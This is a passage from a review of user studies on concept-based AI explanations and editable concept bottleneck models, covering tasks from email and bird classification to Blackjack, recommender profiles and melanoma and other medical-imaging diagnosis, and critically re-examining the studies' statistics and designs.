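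Support did not change participants' confidence about the emails. With birds, median confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 was significantly higher in the editable group (4) than in the unaided group (3). The editable group was not significantly more confident than the label-only group, so the increase may have come from simply seeing a model's label. Unaided participants said they were purely guessing on about one bird in ten, compared with about one in 27 for participants who were shown the concepts.

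Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI support in either study. After excluding non-editors, Bogani and colleagues found a difference on one of the questionnaire's eight statements, that the system can perform the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, the editors' median was 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only groups. The researchers suggest that working with the concepts may have exposed the model's mistakes and lowered people's opinion of it. Sceptical people may also have been more inclined to edit. The model outperformed the unaided participants on both tasks, so the editors, if anything, underrated it.

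An exploratory analysis of the bird study examined cases where the model had the right label but had got some concepts wrong. Each extra error seemed to make people less likely to accept the correct label when they could only view the concepts, but not when they could edit them. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was (*p* = .042). Perhaps a person who fixes a wrong concept and sees that the label stays the same is reassured, while someone who can't fix it sees only the mistake. This would fit with the advantage that people who could edit had on items the model got right, although the researchers call the effect small.

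### Concept explanations as training

Bogani and colleagues withheld feedback partly to keep participants from learning during the task. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) studied learning directly, recruiting novices to play either Connect 4 or Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert play, and then played three more games without help. The expert was an AI agent, but participants weren't told so.

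While the expert played, some participants saw only the game. Others also saw the next move, the next move with numerical values for it and its alternatives, or a reason based on concepts, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". In Connect 4, one group's reasons came from exact rules and another's from a model that had learned to match positions to explanations. In Lunar Lander, Das and colleagues also tested shorter reasons, made by filtering out concepts that weren't urgent, merging repeated instructions into one, or doing both. Each condition had 15 people, for a total of 75 in Connect 4 and 105 in Lunar Lander.

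The table shows the average change in score from the first three games to the last three. The two games use different scales.

| What participants saw | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Move only | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Move and numerical values | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts from exact rules | 0.26 | n/a |
| Concepts from the model | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Concepts from the model, filtered | n/a | 0.03 |
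| Concepts from the model, merged over time | n/a | 0.10 |
| Concepts from the model, filtered and merged | n/a | 0.16 |

In Connect 4, people who saw the model's concepts improved significantly more than those who saw only the moves (the closest equivalent of label-only support). They also did about as well as people whose explanations came from exact rules, even though the model sometimes picked the wrong explanation.

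In Lunar Lander, people learned nothing measurable from the plain concept explanations. The agent acts many times a second, and nearly every action came with the same reasons: it moved the lander closer to the centre, reduced its speed and decreased its tilt. Because the reasons were the same, they couldn't help people choose between actions. Only the version that was both filtered and merged significantly outperformed the baselines, so whether the concepts helped depended on how much of the explanation the researchers cut.

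These gains may not mean that people became better at winning. The score for Connect 4 awarded 1 point for taking the centre or making three in a row, 5 for blocking an opponent's win and 10 for winning, then divided the total by the number of moves. The explanations named these same moves, so a participant who learned to play in the centre whenever possible would score more even if they kept losing. No group received a written list of the strategies, which might have taught people as much as watching an expert with a commentary.

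Each group had 15 people, so the effect sizes are also uncertain. In Connect 4, the model's concepts led to 0.25 more improvement than no explanation, with a margin of error of about 0.16. Participants in every condition tended to believe they had improved, including those whose scores had not.

Das and colleagues show that people can still use what they learned from concept explanations after the explanations are removed. They did not test interventions or decisions made with the explanations on screen.

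### Editing a profile of one's own interests

*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) introduces LACE, a recommender system whose concept bottleneck describes a person instead of a picture. LACE takes documents that a user has saved or written and retrieves a short list of topics to describe them, such as "sentiment analysis". It then ranks new documents by how well they match those topics. Users can change their recommendations by adding, deleting or renaming topics, excluding a topic, or asking for only one.

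LACE pairs each topic name in a user's profile with a numerical summary of the sentences in the user's documents that best match it, so two people with "sentiment analysis" in their profiles can get different papers. When the researchers removed these summaries and used only the names, a standard measure of ranking quality on one set of scientific papers fell from 29.4 to 12.7. The name on each control therefore describes only part of what it controls, as in the leaky models. Mysore and colleagues accept this because they wanted a profile that people could read and steer, and did not aim to make the whole model transparent.

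The first test of the controls used simulated users. Choosing a topic raised a measure of its coverage in the top 20 recommendations from 36.7% to 49.8%, and excluding it lowered the measure to 25.9%. People won't always use the system's preferred term for a topic, but replacing it with a near-synonym made almost no difference to recommendation quality.

Twenty people then used LACE and a comparison system that they could adjust only through the list of papers, not through topics. Mysore and colleagues asked them to supply papers or authors they were interested in, view initial recommendations, and repeatedly edit the profile to improve the recommendations. The researchers report that users' edits significantly improved their recommendations.

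This is evidence that people can use editable concepts to get what they want, but it is hard to apply to tasks like classifying emails or identifying sparrows. Users who delete "sentiment analysis" know whether they want to read about it, but someone who switches on "crested head" may be wrong about the bird. The participants also came to the session to adjust their recommendations, so we can't tell from the study how many people would bother in ordinary use. They were computer science researchers receiving computer science papers, and 15 of them had published, so they were hardly lay people in this domain.

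An edit to a profile also has to last, unlike a correction to one photograph. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender in commercial use that gives explicit edits lasting priority over the interests it infers from behaviour. Without such a rule, a topic the user removed could return to the profile after a few careless clicks.

### When concept support might help

Bogani and colleagues draw on their two experiments to propose three conditions under which concept models are more likely to improve decisions: users are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and users actively use the controls. All three are plausible, but the evidence for each is weaker than readers might assume from the list.

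Unaided people did about equally well on the two tasks, scoring 76% on emails and 73% on birds, but they felt surer about emails. They gave the highest possible confidence rating to 25% of emails and 12% of birds. In the full samples, displaying concepts had a significant advantage over showing only the label just for misclassified emails. This counts against the condition about uncertainty, because people who feel sure have little reason to study an explanation, so concepts might be expected to help more with birds. It also counts against the condition about clear concepts.

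The experiments can't separate the effects of familiarity and concept clarity, because the email task was familiar and had vague concepts, while the bird task was unfamiliar and had visible ones. The tasks also differed in format, with one using text and the other pictures, and correct edits could improve the bird model far more than the email model. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would need to vary familiarity and clarity independently, for example by adding a familiar task with visible concepts and an unfamiliar one with vague concepts.

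The condition about active use depends on comparing people who chose to edit concepts with people who could not edit them. Researchers could test it by requiring a random half of the participants who can edit to confirm or change every concept before answering. This would also show whether editing helps the third of participants who otherwise leave the controls alone, or only slows them down.

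## Clinicians making diagnoses with concept explanations

The participants who sorted emails and sparrows in Bogani and colleagues' study did not do that work professionally. The fullest test of concept explanations with professionals comes from reader studies on melanoma, which causes most skin-cancer deaths.

### A model trained on dermatologists' reasons

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that distinguishes melanomas from nevi (moles) in magnified photographs of the skin. They started from a list of features that dermatologists already use. Signs of melanoma included thick branched lines, grey patterns and black dots at the edge of the lesion, while signs of a nevus included a single pattern and a single colour.

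Fourteen board-certified dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions. For each image, they chose the features that explained the diagnosis and outlined them. The researchers told them the true diagnosis in advance so that misdiagnoses would not spoil the annotations. But someone who knows that a lesion is a melanoma will look for signs of melanoma and may find faint ones, so a detector trained on these annotations to find a feature may partly have learned to recognize the diagnosis instead.

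The network learned which features were present and also where to look for them. For the second part, the researchers used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions of an image influenced a network's output. If *A* is the Grad-CAM map for a feature and *H* is the region that the dermatologists outlined, their overlap is:

*overlap = 2AH / (A + H)*

If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the overlap is 120/200, or 0.6. The location penalty, *L_A*, is 1 minus the average overlap over all features and images. The researchers added it to *L_C*, the usual penalty for getting the features wrong:

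*L = L_C + 10 × L_A*

After training, the network concentrated on the lesion much more than an ordinary network did. Its average Grad-CAM value was 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network.

The system diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features, and a nevus otherwise. This rule was not learned, and it makes the system a concept bottleneck model with a label predictor simple enough to apply by hand. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on melanomas and on nevi) was 81%, about the same as the ordinary network's 80%.

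Clinicians saw a written description of each detected feature, with an outline around the relevant part of the lesion and a note on whether the evidence was strong. The dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected coloured heatmaps because the colours hid the lesion. The clinicians could not edit the features, so the study tested explanations but not interventions.

### Three readings of the same lesions

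Between July and December 2022, clinicians diagnosed the same lesions in three phases, at least two weeks apart. The researchers did not tell them that the lesions were the same. Each clinician saw 15 images (seven melanomas, seven nevi and one repeat) from a pool of 196 lesions.

In phase 1, the clinicians made diagnoses without AI. They also picked features from the list and marked them on the image, as the annotators had done. In phase 2, they saw the model's diagnosis, and in phase 3, they also saw its explanation. The 116 people who finished were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Seven had joined from a pilot study and skipped phase 1, so comparisons with unaided diagnosis use the other 109.

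| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | n/a | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | n/a | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnosis raised accuracy by about six points (*P* < 0.0001). The explanation added 0.9 points, which was not significant (*P* = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The study therefore provides no good evidence that explanations improved accuracy beyond the diagnosis alone, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. A rough calculation from the *P* value puts the true effect between a loss of one point and a gain of nearly three.

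In phase 3, the model's balanced accuracy was about eight points above the clinicians' average, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction. But they could not have known which of their disagreements with the model were mistakes.

The agreement figures suggest why the explanation added so little. Every lesion was either a melanoma or a nevus, so a clinician who disagreed with a wrong prediction diagnosed the lesion correctly. If the model was right on about 81% of the lesions, the published figures imply roughly the following accuracy for clinicians.

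| | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | about 80% | about 82% |
| Model wrong | 37% | 32% |

The explanation seems to have made clinicians slightly more willing to accept the model's predictions, which helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. The overall rise in agreement was significant (*P* = 0.009), but the rise in agreement with its wrong predictions was not (*P* = 0.126), so the evidence that the explanation increased over-reliance is only suggestive.

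Accuracy in this study also doesn't fully capture what matters to a patient. Clinicians could answer "nevus (leave in)", "nevus (excise)" or "melanoma", and the researchers counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. A clinician who answered "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma was therefore counted as wrong, although in practice the lesion would have been removed.

### How much confidence and trust rose

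Chanda and colleagues report that, compared with plain AI, the explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the model's diagnoses by 17.52%. These percentages make the changes look larger than they were. The averages in the paper imply that, on scales from 1 to 10, confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each.

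The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change in each rating. If one clinician's trust rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another's falls from 4 to 2 (−50%), the average change is +25%, even though the average rating stays at 3. The significance tests probably overstate how certain the increases are, because they treated 1,714 pairs of ratings from only 116 people as independent.

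Trust depended much more on whether the clinician and the model had reached the same diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. The strength of the evidence that the model reported made no difference to trust, which is disappointing because the display was meant to warn people when the model is unsure.

The researchers also tested whether clinicians trust a model more when its reasons match their own. When the clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the model's features matched those the clinician had picked in phase 1 (a correlation of 0.23). When both diagnosed a nevus, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.1). The researchers attribute this to "melanoma simulator", a label for a nevus that resembles a melanoma. One annotator had applied it to most of the nevi, so the model used it very often, and many participants disagreed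 with it.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another about the features. Pairs of clinicians assessing the same lesion had an average overlap of 0.28, on a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical choices). Two people who each picked two features and shared one would score 0.5. The average overlap between a clinician and the model was 0.27. The paper describes this as strong alignment, but it is weak, and about the same as the alignment between clinicians. If a later version let dermatologists correct the features, different dermatologists would often enter different corrections.

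### What the fixed order leaves uncertain

Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the explanation was not the only difference between phases 2 and 3. In phase 3, clinicians were seeing the lesions for at least the second time, and most for the third, and they had more experience with the system. Either could have raised confidence and trust. Practice would also tend to raise accuracy, so the extra 0.9 points are, if anything, an overestimate of the explanation's contribution, though boredom in the final round could have lowered accuracy.

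Phase 1 may also have reduced the benefit that explanations added over plain AI. Before they saw any predictions, nearly all the clinicians had spent up to half an hour choosing and marking features on the same lesions. If concept displays help partly by directing attention to the right features, clinicians could already have had some of that benefit in phase 2, when they used plain AI. Randomising the order would have reduced these problems, and a second group that used plain AI in both phases 2 and 3 would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

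The six-point gain from the model's diagnosis has the same weakness but more support from other studies. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, reviewed nine studies of dermatologists with and without AI, including this one, and accuracy rose with AI in all nine. However, only six of 130 papers on AI for melanoma from 2019 and 2023 made such a comparison.

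### The eye-tracking study

The same group then obtained a positive result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had dermatologists diagnose 16 lesions each, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. The dermatologists used AI without explanations first, then AI with explanations at least two weeks later, again on the same lesions. Neither phase tested them without AI.

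| | Dermatologists analysed | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated device | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |
| Combined | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 50 as the number who completed the webcam study.) The combined gain of 2.8 points is less than half a lesion per dermatologist. It is also close to the largest effect consistent with the earlier study's results, so the two studies don't really contradict each other.

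Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better result. The model was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the researchers' own test set. It showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the earlier system could show several. Dermatologists also had fewer distractions, because they no longer rated their confidence and trust. Any of these changes could have helped, but the researchers made them all at once, so their effects can't be separated.

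The order of the phases could also have affected the results. In 2024, most clinicians got the explanation on their third reading of the lesions, so any benefit from reading them a second time was attributed to plain AI. In 2025, clinicians got the explanation on their second reading, so that benefit was attributed to the explanation. The researchers cite evidence that radiologists are poor at recognising images they have seen before. This makes it less likely that clinicians remembered particular lesions, but they could still have become better at the task or more used to the system.

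The 2024 system could diagnose melanoma only if it detected two melanoma features. To train the newer system on images without annotated features, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so its diagnosis no longer depended on the features it listed. A dermatologist might still benefit from reading that a lesion has grey patterns, but those patterns might not be why the model called it a melanoma. The result is therefore better evidence for displaying relevant features beside a diagnosis than for concept bottleneck models.

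The eye-tracking results mostly concern effort. Dermatologists made more fixations, or pauses of the gaze on one spot, when they disagreed with the model than when they agreed, averaging 19.6 versus 14.2 with plain AI and 22.7 versus 16.7 with explanations. Fixations probably rose with explanations because there was more to look at. The counts don't show whether dermatologists used the explanations to find the model's mistakes, and the main results don't report accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect predictions.

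The two studies differ on who benefits most. In 2024, clinicians with more involvement in dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanation (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely practised it had the highest accuracy with plain AI, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. In 2025, the researchers measured experience in years and found no relationship (−0.08). *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 223 physicians that suggests the opposite of the 2024 dermoscopy result. Annotations on chest x-rays improved diagnosis among internal and emergency medicine physicians but not significantly among radiologists. Those annotations showed a location and did not list concepts. Perhaps a feature list helps people who already use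 its vocabulary, while a mark on the image helps people who don't know where to look, but nobody has tested the two displays on the same clinicians.

### Concepts in ultrasound, endoscopy and MRI

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-seven used heatmaps or other attribution methods, which show how much each part of the input mattered, and only six used concepts. The reviewers conclude that concepts and examples affect clinical decisions more robustly than heatmaps do. They included neither melanoma study, possibly because their search required words such as "survey" or "questionnaire". Their conclusion therefore does not account for the large concept study that found no significant gain in accuracy.

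Bashir and colleagues (2025) ran the largest concept study in the review, testing explanations of fetal growth scans with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. Their system based its explanations on anatomical landmarks and image quality, and clinicians judged these useful in about three-quarters of cases. The study was prospective, meaning the researchers collected new cases as they went, and it is one of only eight that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias. That rating concerns how well the study answered its own question, which the review classifies as whether clinicians understood the explanations and found them useful, not whether their decisions improved.

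A smaller ultrasound experiment, reported in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, did measure performance. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 images at each of three stages. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, though the second drop was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the results are compatible with explanations reducing the error by nearly seven days or increasing it by about four, so the experiment provides little evidence about their effect. It does show how a tool could be rated useful mainly because its predictions help.

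The same problem affects how the reviewers count results. They list 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect on decisions, including an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI and heatmaps, but it was already 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and the further gain from heatmaps was not significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% were wrong.

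| | Clinicians | Unaided | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or nevus (concepts) | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain tumour grade (heatmaps) | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Fetal age (average error) | 10 | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In all three experiments, more than 80% of the total improvement came with the prediction. Concepts added 0.9 points in the melanoma study, and heatmaps added 0.8 in the brain tumour study. The tasks are too different to show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well, but these results do not support the idea that concepts help where heatmaps don't.

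Clinicians may nevertheless like concepts better. Storås and colleagues (2025) showed five gastroenterologists several explanations of a model that detects disease in the digestive tract. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors said they preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps for their clinical relevance. Five doctors can explain in useful detail why they prefer one display. But their preference is weak evidence of what other gastroenterologists would choose, and no evidence of which display would help them find more disease.

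### Three studies of prostate MRI

Ud Din and colleagues' most direct comparison of attribution maps and concept explanations comes from radiologists reading prostate MRI scans. Gulum and colleagues tested attribution maps in two studies, published in 2022 and 2024, with ten readers in each. In the first, the maps did not improve lesion detection. In the second, radiologists rated them poorly for trust, understandability and usefulness, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues (2023) gave seven radiologists interactive concept explanations and obtained positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of PI-RADS scores, which radiologists use to rate how likely a lesion is to be a significant cancer.

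The reviewers infer that the type of explanation matters at least as much as whether there is one. They acknowledge that the studies differ in design and size, but these differences leave the inference with little support. The two teams used different models and different readers, and one task was to find lesions while the other was to score them. Poorly placed maps may reflect a poor model or a poor choice of attribution method, and a concept display built on the same model might have been just as inaccurate. The two negative studies are also companions from one team, so they shouldn't be counted as two fully independent results.

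Even if the difference between the teams' results is real, it may not be due to the concepts. Hamm and colleagues' explanations were interactive and the attribution maps apparently were not, so radiologists may have benefited from exploring the model's output. A convincing test would use one model and one set of scans, and randomly assign radiologists to see the prediction alone or with an attribution map, static concepts, or interactive concepts.

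There is even less evidence on safety. The review lists five studies that used TCAV or concept bottleneck models, but none is among the 11 that considered whether explanations lead clinicians to accept wrong predictions. The closest evidence comes from Gallée and colleagues (2024), whose explanations included prototypes (typical examples the model has learned) and scores for individual attributes. Their six readers became more confident in the model's predictions, whether those were right or wrong.

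### Pathologists steering an image search

In most of these studies, clinicians could read the concepts but not change them. Furby and colleagues' skin experiment with 12 dermatology participants is an exception. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of expert control. In that study, pathologists used a search engine to find past tissue images resembling a new patient's. Such a search may match images on the wrong feature, for example returning tissue with the same colour when the pathologist needs glands of the same shape. The pathologists could refine a search by selecting part of the image, choosing good examples among the results, or asking for more or less of a clinical concept.

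Pathologists preferred these tools to an ordinary search interface, found more useful images with them and trusted the algorithm more. Their diagnoses were no less accurate with the tools, but the researchers did not claim any improvement in accuracy. Some pathologists also used the controls to test the algorithm and to work out whether a strange result was its mistake or their own.

Using this kind of control is easier than correcting a concept bottleneck model. A pathologist who asks for more of a concept is only saying what to look for, so there is no true value to get wrong, and a bad request only returns unhelpful images. A dermatologist who changes "grey patterns" to absent in a concept bottleneck model could be wrong about the image, and the change may alter the model's diagnosis. The image search results therefore show that experts will use concept controls and can learn from them,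 but not whether experts' corrections would make a diagnostic model more accurate.

### Rating an explanation without making a diagnosis

In many clinical evaluations, one or more specialists only judge whether a model's explanations make medical sense, without making a diagnosis. In eight of the 51 studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, one to three specialists checked the explanations by eye, and in another 13, clinicians filled in questionnaires. Such checks are sometimes the only involvement that clinicians have. In one study in Allen and colleagues' review, for example, two dermatologists marked the relevant parts of a lesion and judged which of five heatmap methods matched best. Most studies do less than this. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, only 17 of 387 studies of explainable AI for ultrasound evaluated their explanations beyond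 presenting them.

When a paper introduces a medical concept bottleneck model and reports that a radiologist found its concepts clinically plausible, this shows less than a reader study would, because a plausible explanation may not be the real reason for the prediction. A network with separate outputs for features and diagnosis, like the one in the eye-tracking study, could correctly list "grey patterns" while basing its diagnosis on a ruler beside the lesion, and a clinician could not tell this from the explanation.

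Highly plausible explanations can even be unhelpful. In a hypothetical example, a model reads 100 x-rays and gets 80 right, and a radiologist rates its explanations in two different displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible when the model is right | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Plausible when the model is wrong | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Plausible overall | 89% | 78% |
| Model right, given a plausible explanation | 81% | 92% |

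Display A gets the better rating, but a doctor learns almost nothing from a plausible explanation on it, because the chance that the model is right rises only from 80% to 81%. On display B, a plausible explanation raises that chance to 92%, and an implausible one is a strong warning that the model may be wrong. To tell these displays apart, researchers need ratings for both the model's errors and its successes, from a rater who doesn't know which is which. They would still need a reader study to find out whether doctors act on the warning.

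Relying on a single rater is also a problem. The clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study overlapped little in the features they chose for the same lesion, so one specialist's approval may not predict another's. For the same reason, Ud Din and colleagues rate every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well the researchers carried it out. These include the gastroenterology study and the concept study of prostate MRI.

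Expert ratings are more useful before a reader study than in place of one. If a few dermatologists had first reviewed the melanoma system's explanations for nevi, they would probably have objected to "melanoma simulator", and the researchers could have corrected the annotations before showing that explanation to 116 clinicians.

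## Lay participants and experts compared

Furby and colleagues tested concept explanations on both lay participants and clinicians, giving both groups similar interfaces and editable concepts. Their work comes closest to comparing how the two groups use a concept bottleneck model, although the groups did different tasks.

### Skin lesions and card games

The 12 experts were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts to predict whether a lesion was malignant. It classified 88.5% of its test images correctly, but only seven of the ten photographs in the study.

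The screen showed the photograph, the model's diagnosis and a scrollable list of concepts, each with a slider for setting its value from 0 to 1. One of the two expert groups also saw saliency maps, a type of heatmap.

The 104 lay participants were mostly university staff and students, and their Blackjack experience ranged from none to considerable. In Blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. At each turn, participants could take another card, stop, or surrender for a smaller loss. The model read the cards from a picture and recommended a move. Its concepts covered the total of the player's hand, whether the hand had an ace counting as 11, the dealer's first card, and whether the dealer had more than one card. The researchers took the correct moves from a strategy guide, so a move that matched the guide counted as correct even if the player then lost.

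Everyone played one game alone and then 14 with a model. There were eight groups, one for each combination of two models and four displays: the recommended move only, the move with concepts, editable concepts, and editable concepts with saliency maps. The accurate model recommended the correct move for 98.9% of its test images. The researchers trained the inaccurate model on cards with a different design for aces and sevens, then tested it on ordinary cards, where it was right 81.3% of the time.

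### Correcting the model and experimenting with it

Furby and colleagues counted an edit as an error correction if the participant changed the concept only once for that image or move and set it within 0.1 of 0 or 1. They called all other edits feature adjustments ("exploratory edits" in the table), and thought that people made these when they were unsure about a concept or wanted to see how the model would respond. The table's last row is calculated from the average number of edits per image or move.

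| | Experts | Lay, accurate model | Lay, inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who could edit | 12 | 26 | 26 |
| Edits | 93 | 84 | 159 |
| Error corrections | 48 | 11 | 72 |
| Exploratory edits | 45 | 73 | 87 |
| Edits that changed the model's label | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Images or moves with at least one edit | 32 | 20 | 40 |

Seven of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 lay participants with sliders used them. The experts edited 32 of their 120 images. The lay participants edited 60 moves, about 2% of the roughly 2,500 that all eight groups seem to have made with a model. Any evidence from these studies about the effects of editing comes from these 92 cases.

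The sorting rule classifies edits as exploration or correction by where the person left the slider, which can misjudge their purpose. A dermatologist who is fairly sure that a lesion has scale and sets the concept to 0.8 counts as exploring, and a player who pushes a slider to the end out of curiosity counts as correcting. Still, the lay results make sense. People with the accurate model had little to correct and mostly explored, while nearly half of the edits to the inaccurate model were corrections. Players also edited correct concepts less as the games went on but kept making about two edits per move when concepts were wrong, so they could evidently tell when the model had misread the cards.

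The even split among the experts means less, because two of them made almost 60 of the 93 edits. The group with saliency maps made only 11 edits and the other group made 82, so most of the two experts' edits must have been in the group without maps. These two people may explain the difference between the groups, which would be much smaller without them. Furby and colleagues suggest instead that the maps gave people enough insight without editing.

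### Did editing change how often people agreed with the model?

The researchers measured trust as agreement with the model. After an edit, participants could agree with more than one model label, so the researchers reported several versions of this measure.

| Share of decisions matching the model | Experts | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| No edit made | 81.8% | 77.1% |
| Edit made: match with the first label | 65.6% | 76.7% |
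| Edit made: match with the final label | 65.6% | 83.3% |
| Edit made: match with any label shown | 78.1% | 86.7% |

Furby and colleagues conclude that experts who did not edit trusted the model too much, since they agreed with it about 82% of the time and it was right only 70% of the time. On edited images, agreement with the first label was about 66%, which they take as a sign that editing helped experts match their trust to the model's accuracy. But a dermatologist is more likely to edit an image when the diagnosis looks wrong, so the disagreement may have come first and caused the editing. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported *p* of 0.03 suggests, because that value comes from a one-tailed test and a two-tailed test would give about 0.06.

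They also report that experts' agreement with the model rose by almost 13 points after editing, and conclude that editing increased trust. The rise appears only if matching any label the model gave counts as agreement. There were only two possible diagnoses, so when an edit flipped the label, the model had given both and the expert was certain to match one. Experts agreed with the final label exactly as often as with the first.

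The lay result has a similar problem. The researchers found that editing significantly increased agreement (*p* = 0.041, one-tailed). A rough calculation gives almost the same *p*-value if a match with any label counts as agreement, but about 0.13 if only a match with the final label counts. Players agreed with the first label on 46 of the 60 edited moves and with the final label on 50.

Another comparison relies on a mistake in the paper. Furby and colleagues write that lay agreement, at 77.3% overall, was below the models' task accuracies of 99.8% and 96.4%. According to their methods section, those are the concept accuracies, and the models chose the correct move 98.9% and 81.3% of the time. The error appears in both the preprint and the published version. Correcting it barely changes the comparison for the accurate model. But players agreed with 74.6% of the inaccurate model's recommendations,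 which is about 7 points below its task accuracy rather than 22.

### Whether people made better decisions

The experts diagnosed 78.3% of the lesions correctly: 88.3% of the melanomas and 68.3% of the keratoses. Together with the agreement figures, this implies that they were right on roughly 90% of the images the model got right and about half of those it got wrong. The estimate for the images it got wrong is based on only three photographs.

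The study had no unaided or label-only group, so it's unclear how much the model contributed to the 78.3%. Experts who edited at least once scored 78.6%, and those who never edited scored 78.0%. The group with saliency maps scored 81.7% and the other group scored 75.0%, a difference of two-thirds of an image per person (*p* = 0.09, one-tailed).

The lay study can separate the effect of the concepts from that of the recommendation. For the groups with editable concepts, it reports accuracy separately for people who edited and people who didn't. Each group's average must lie between these two figures, so the table gives a range where they differ.

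| Lay accuracy | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts | 83.8% to 86.6% | 75.7% to 84.3% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps | 83.4% | 83.5% to 86.6% |
| Model alone, on its test images | 98.9% | 81.3% |

Accuracy was 74.4% in the first game, which everyone played without a model. This is a poor baseline because people were still getting used to the task.

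Showing the concepts raised accuracy by 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the inaccurate one. For the two models combined, Furby and colleagues report *p* = 0.042 from a one-tailed test, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Any benefit may also have had little to do with understanding the model, because the concepts included the hand's total and whether an ace counted as 11, which beginners would otherwise have had to work out themselves.

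Being able to edit the concepts did not add to this benefit. With the accurate model, the two groups that could edit scored four to eight points lower than the group that could only look, although with 13 people in each group this could be chance. With the inaccurate model, people who edited did better than people in the same group who didn't, by about nine points without saliency maps and three with them. But participants chose whether to edit, as in Bogani and colleagues' bird study, and overall there was no significant difference between those who edited and those who could have but didn't (*p* = 0.195).

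Two of the summary rows in the paper's results seem to be swapped. The paper gives 83.3% as the average for lay participants who edited, but that is lower than the average of every subgroup it covers. If so, editors scored 84.7% and everyone else 83.3%.

### Better concepts without better labels

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by entering the true concept values, which improved the model's labels. Furby and colleagues repeated the measurement with values that people entered, using only the images and moves that someone had edited. They tracked precision, the share of concepts marked present that are actually present, and recall, the share of concepts actually present that are marked present.

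| | Concepts after editing | Labels after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | At least as accurate as before | Nearly as accurate for up to three edits, then worse |
| Lay, accurate model | Lower precision; recall fell, then recovered from about the fourth edit | Slightly worse, then much worse |
| Lay, inaccurate model | At least as accurate as before | At least as accurate as before |

The researchers attribute this to people and models weighing concepts differently. For example, a dermatologist may correct a concept that matters a lot to dermatologists but hardly affects the model's diagnosis. As evidence, they note that few edits changed the label, and they cite Barker and colleagues, who found that a model did worse with concepts chosen by people than with concepts chosen by an algorithm.

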